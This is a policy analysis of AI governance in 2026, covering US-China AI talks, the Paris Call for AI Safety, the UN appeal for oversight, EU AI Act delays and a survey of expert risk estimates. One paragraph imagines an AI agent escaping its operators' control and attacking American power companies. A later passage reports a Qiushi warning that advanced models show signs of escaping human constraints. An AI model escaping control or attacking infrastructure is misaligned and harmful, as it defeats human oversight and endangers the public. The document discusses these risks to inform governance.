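During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would discuss guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. He also announced plans for a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI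 risks* calls this a significant outcome that attracted little attention.

The US-China AI talks in September would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent used them to propose a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

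Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to continue the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

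An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if the two countries distrust each other. Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escaped its operators' control and began attacking American power companies. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help engineers stop the agent. But the channel works only if a government is willing to admit an embarrassing failure, and a government that stays silent may never face consequences.

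Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but may not be able to prevent mistakes.

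These talks are some evidence against the view that race framing prevents cooperation, because the Trump administration often uses that framing but has agreed to more with China on AI than the Biden administration did. Trump may have had an advantage at home, since Myrick's experiment suggests that Republicans would accept more from him than from Biden.

The talks made progress on the subjects with the least rivalry. Neither country falls behind the other by keeping AI models away from terrorists or reporting an accident. Security competition would be much stronger over limits on how capable either country's models may become, and nobody has announced any. If the United States is willing to talk because it is ahead, as Bessent says, it may become less willing as China catches up.

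### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

At the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had argued in September that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. Trump seems to object to rules made by many countries together, since he was reaching a separate understanding with China in the same city.

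Ten days earlier, French President Emmanuel Macron had hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), calls for governments, researchers and developers to create a common framework for testing advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

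The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. That count omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. By both counts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Bessent took part in the discussions.

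CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A country or company would have given up little by signing, so fear of falling behind is a poor explanation for refusing to sign.

For the United States, the most likely reason is Trump's general opposition to global AI rules. Some of the promises would be awkward for China's government whatever its view of AI risk, because a one-party state has reasons not to protect whistleblowers or give independent evaluators a role. Commercial interest does not clearly explain the position of Google and Meta, because their closest competitors signed. Both companies also made the voluntary commitments in Seoul and later joined the White House accord, so they do not object to every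 promise of this kind.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline falls more than a year before Trump's term ends, so the other countries will have to win over a president who opposes global rules or go ahead without the United States, as the WHO's members did with their pandemic agreement. A framework without the United States could still create common tests and reporting rules, but it could not limit the most important models, because the most advanced developers are American.

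### What changed with the American president

The American record shows both change and continuity:

| Subject | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| **General AI summits** | Signed the Bletchley declaration | Refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
| **UN resolutions on autonomous weapons** | Voted for them in 2023 and 2024 | Voted against in 2025 |
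| **Summits on responsible military AI** | Endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts | Did not endorse the 2026 text |
| **Talks with China** | One formal round on AI, agreement on nuclear weapons | Continuing dialogue, incident channel, agreement on military decisions |
| **New treaty on autonomous weapons** | Opposed | Opposed |
| **Chip sales to China** | Restricted | Loosened, then tightened again |

Changes of US administration most clearly affected votes and signatures at large international meetings. A Democratic president would probably have signed the Paris statement in 2025 and perhaps the Paris Call. But those texts were not binding, and neither administration offered to accept binding limits on the most advanced American models. Domestic politics can therefore more easily explain why some modest cooperation was lost than why strong cooperation was absent.

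AI became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, and Chinese models improved, so a second Biden term might also have brought new positions. The greater progress with China under Trump may owe more to growing alarm about AI than to his politics.

### China without competitive elections

China's leaders do not compete for votes in national elections, yet China has refused several of the same texts as the United States. It also did not endorse the 2024 declaration on military AI, although the Biden administration did. A major power can therefore resist limits without electoral competition. Security competition fits China's behaviour on weapons well. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few armed forces would want.

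China's leaders still have domestic incentives. They may fear looking weak to nationalists or giving party rivals an argument against them. Comparing China with the United States can show that elections are not the only cause of refusals, but not that elections have no effect on the United States.

Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger. In November 2026 the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). That month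 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

A warning in a party journal is more informative than a speech to foreign diplomats, because party officials read the journal for guidance. But the warning does not commit China to anything. China also has a reason to talk about safety while it is behind, since a joint slowdown would reduce the American lead. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that China's leaders would accept limits.

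### Europe's delays

The European Union is a test of whether competitiveness concerns can weaken AI rules without a populist leader. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is among the world's most extensive AI laws. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, saying that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it proposed a delay until August 2028. Member states and the European Parliament supported postponement.

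The Commission's leaders come from established parties, so concern about competitiveness seems able to weaken rules even without populism. But other factors may also have contributed. The technical standards that companies needed to follow were not ready, which gave the Commission a practical reason for delay. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to relax its digital rules, and right-wing populists hold many seats in the Parliament.

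The delays also left in place most of the rules for general-purpose models, including those meant to reduce catastrophic risks. European companies would gain from looser rules on everyday uses, but only a few of them build the largest models. Commercial interest may therefore threaten the rules on everyday uses much more than those on the largest models.

On 2 December 2026, three weeks after the Paris Call on safety, Macron's office published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Macron's support for both calls suggests that a government can promote its own industry without rejecting international safety agreements.

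### Does race framing damage cooperation?

The most direct evidence that race framing harms cooperation is a Chinese participant's complaint at the 2025 Shanghai conference that the American AI Action Plan undercut advocates of safety. It is plausible that rhetoric in one country could weaken moderates in another in this way. But the complaint is one unnamed person's opinion, which the American researcher Samm Sacks passed on to a journalist. It includes no example of a Chinese safety rule that failed as a result, and the participant may have had other reasons to criticise the United States.

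Later events do not fit the complaint very well. Within days of the American plan, China published its own plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The warnings in *Qiushi* came more than a year later, when American politicians were still talking about a race. That rhetoric evidently did not silence Chinese advocates of safety, though they might have achieved more without it.

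*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that export controls reflect a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes countries less willing to cooperate, but it does not measure this effect. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the report, and contributors included employees of Chinese companies that the controls affect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the study of race framing behind Transformer's article, so the report and the study are not independent sources.

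Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, also criticises the American plan because it treats AI as a zero-sum contest. But his historical comparison offers some grounds for hope, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while they were racing to the moon. Rivals can apparently agree on limits while still talking about winning, at least when the limits do not decide who wins.

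Scientists have kept working together too. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting report, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They concluded that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", even for competitors. However, people who attend such a meeting are probably more willing to cooperate than their employers or governments, and taking part did not require anyone to delay a product.

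### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 kinds of risk would cause over five years. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this cause at 16.6% if governments and companies continued as they were, and at about 7% if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophes included losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death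 alone.

In their comments, experts said that race pressures and first-mover advantages make the most severe risks worse. They also rated governance failure as a severe risk. Saeri and colleagues connect these findings to a collective action problem among developers. They add that most laws operate within one country, although some of the risks require international coordination.

These answers support the view that security competition and commercial interest are obstacles, but the survey was not designed to compare explanations. It asked experts to rate risks, not reasons for failed negotiations, and none of the 24 risks was about populism or partisan hostility. The fall from 16.6% to 7% also assumes that governments make an effort, and the survey did not ask what would persuade them to make one.

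Another limit is that about 79% of the panel's members came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. Most members also rated only the risks they knew well. The panel answered before the American and Chinese talks of 2026, which might have changed some members' views.

### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation accounts for some of the refusals and has trouble with others:

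| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic politics** | The American votes and refusals that followed the change of president | China's refusals, and Trump's agreements with Xi |
| **Security competition** | Resistance to limits on weapons, and the chip controls | Refusal to sign statements that limit nothing |
| **Commercial interest** | Pressure to delay the EU's rules, and Vance's complaints about regulation | Google and Meta refusing a text that their competitors signed |
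| **Weak verification** | The lack of binding limits on military or advanced AI | Refusal to sign statements with nothing to verify |

Domestic politics therefore seems to matter most when an agreement requires the least of governments. A government can then decide according to its attitude to international bodies or what its supporters like. When an agreement would limit weapons or advanced models, a government must also consider whether its rival would cheat, and in such cases very different governments have behaved alike.

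But voluntary declarations may help countries reach stronger agreements later. Countries that share test methods and incident reports learn what they could later verify. If populist politics keeps the United States out of that work, it could make a binding agreement harder to reach years later, even though the immediate obstacle would appear to be verification.

The 2028 US presidential election could help distinguish between these explanations. If a Democrat wins and the United States signs declarations like the Paris Call but still agrees to no binding limits with China, that would suggest that security competition and weak verification are the main obstacles to strong agreements. If the new president quickly reaches a deal that includes inspections, and Trump had refused one on similar terms, domestic politics would look much more important than it does now.
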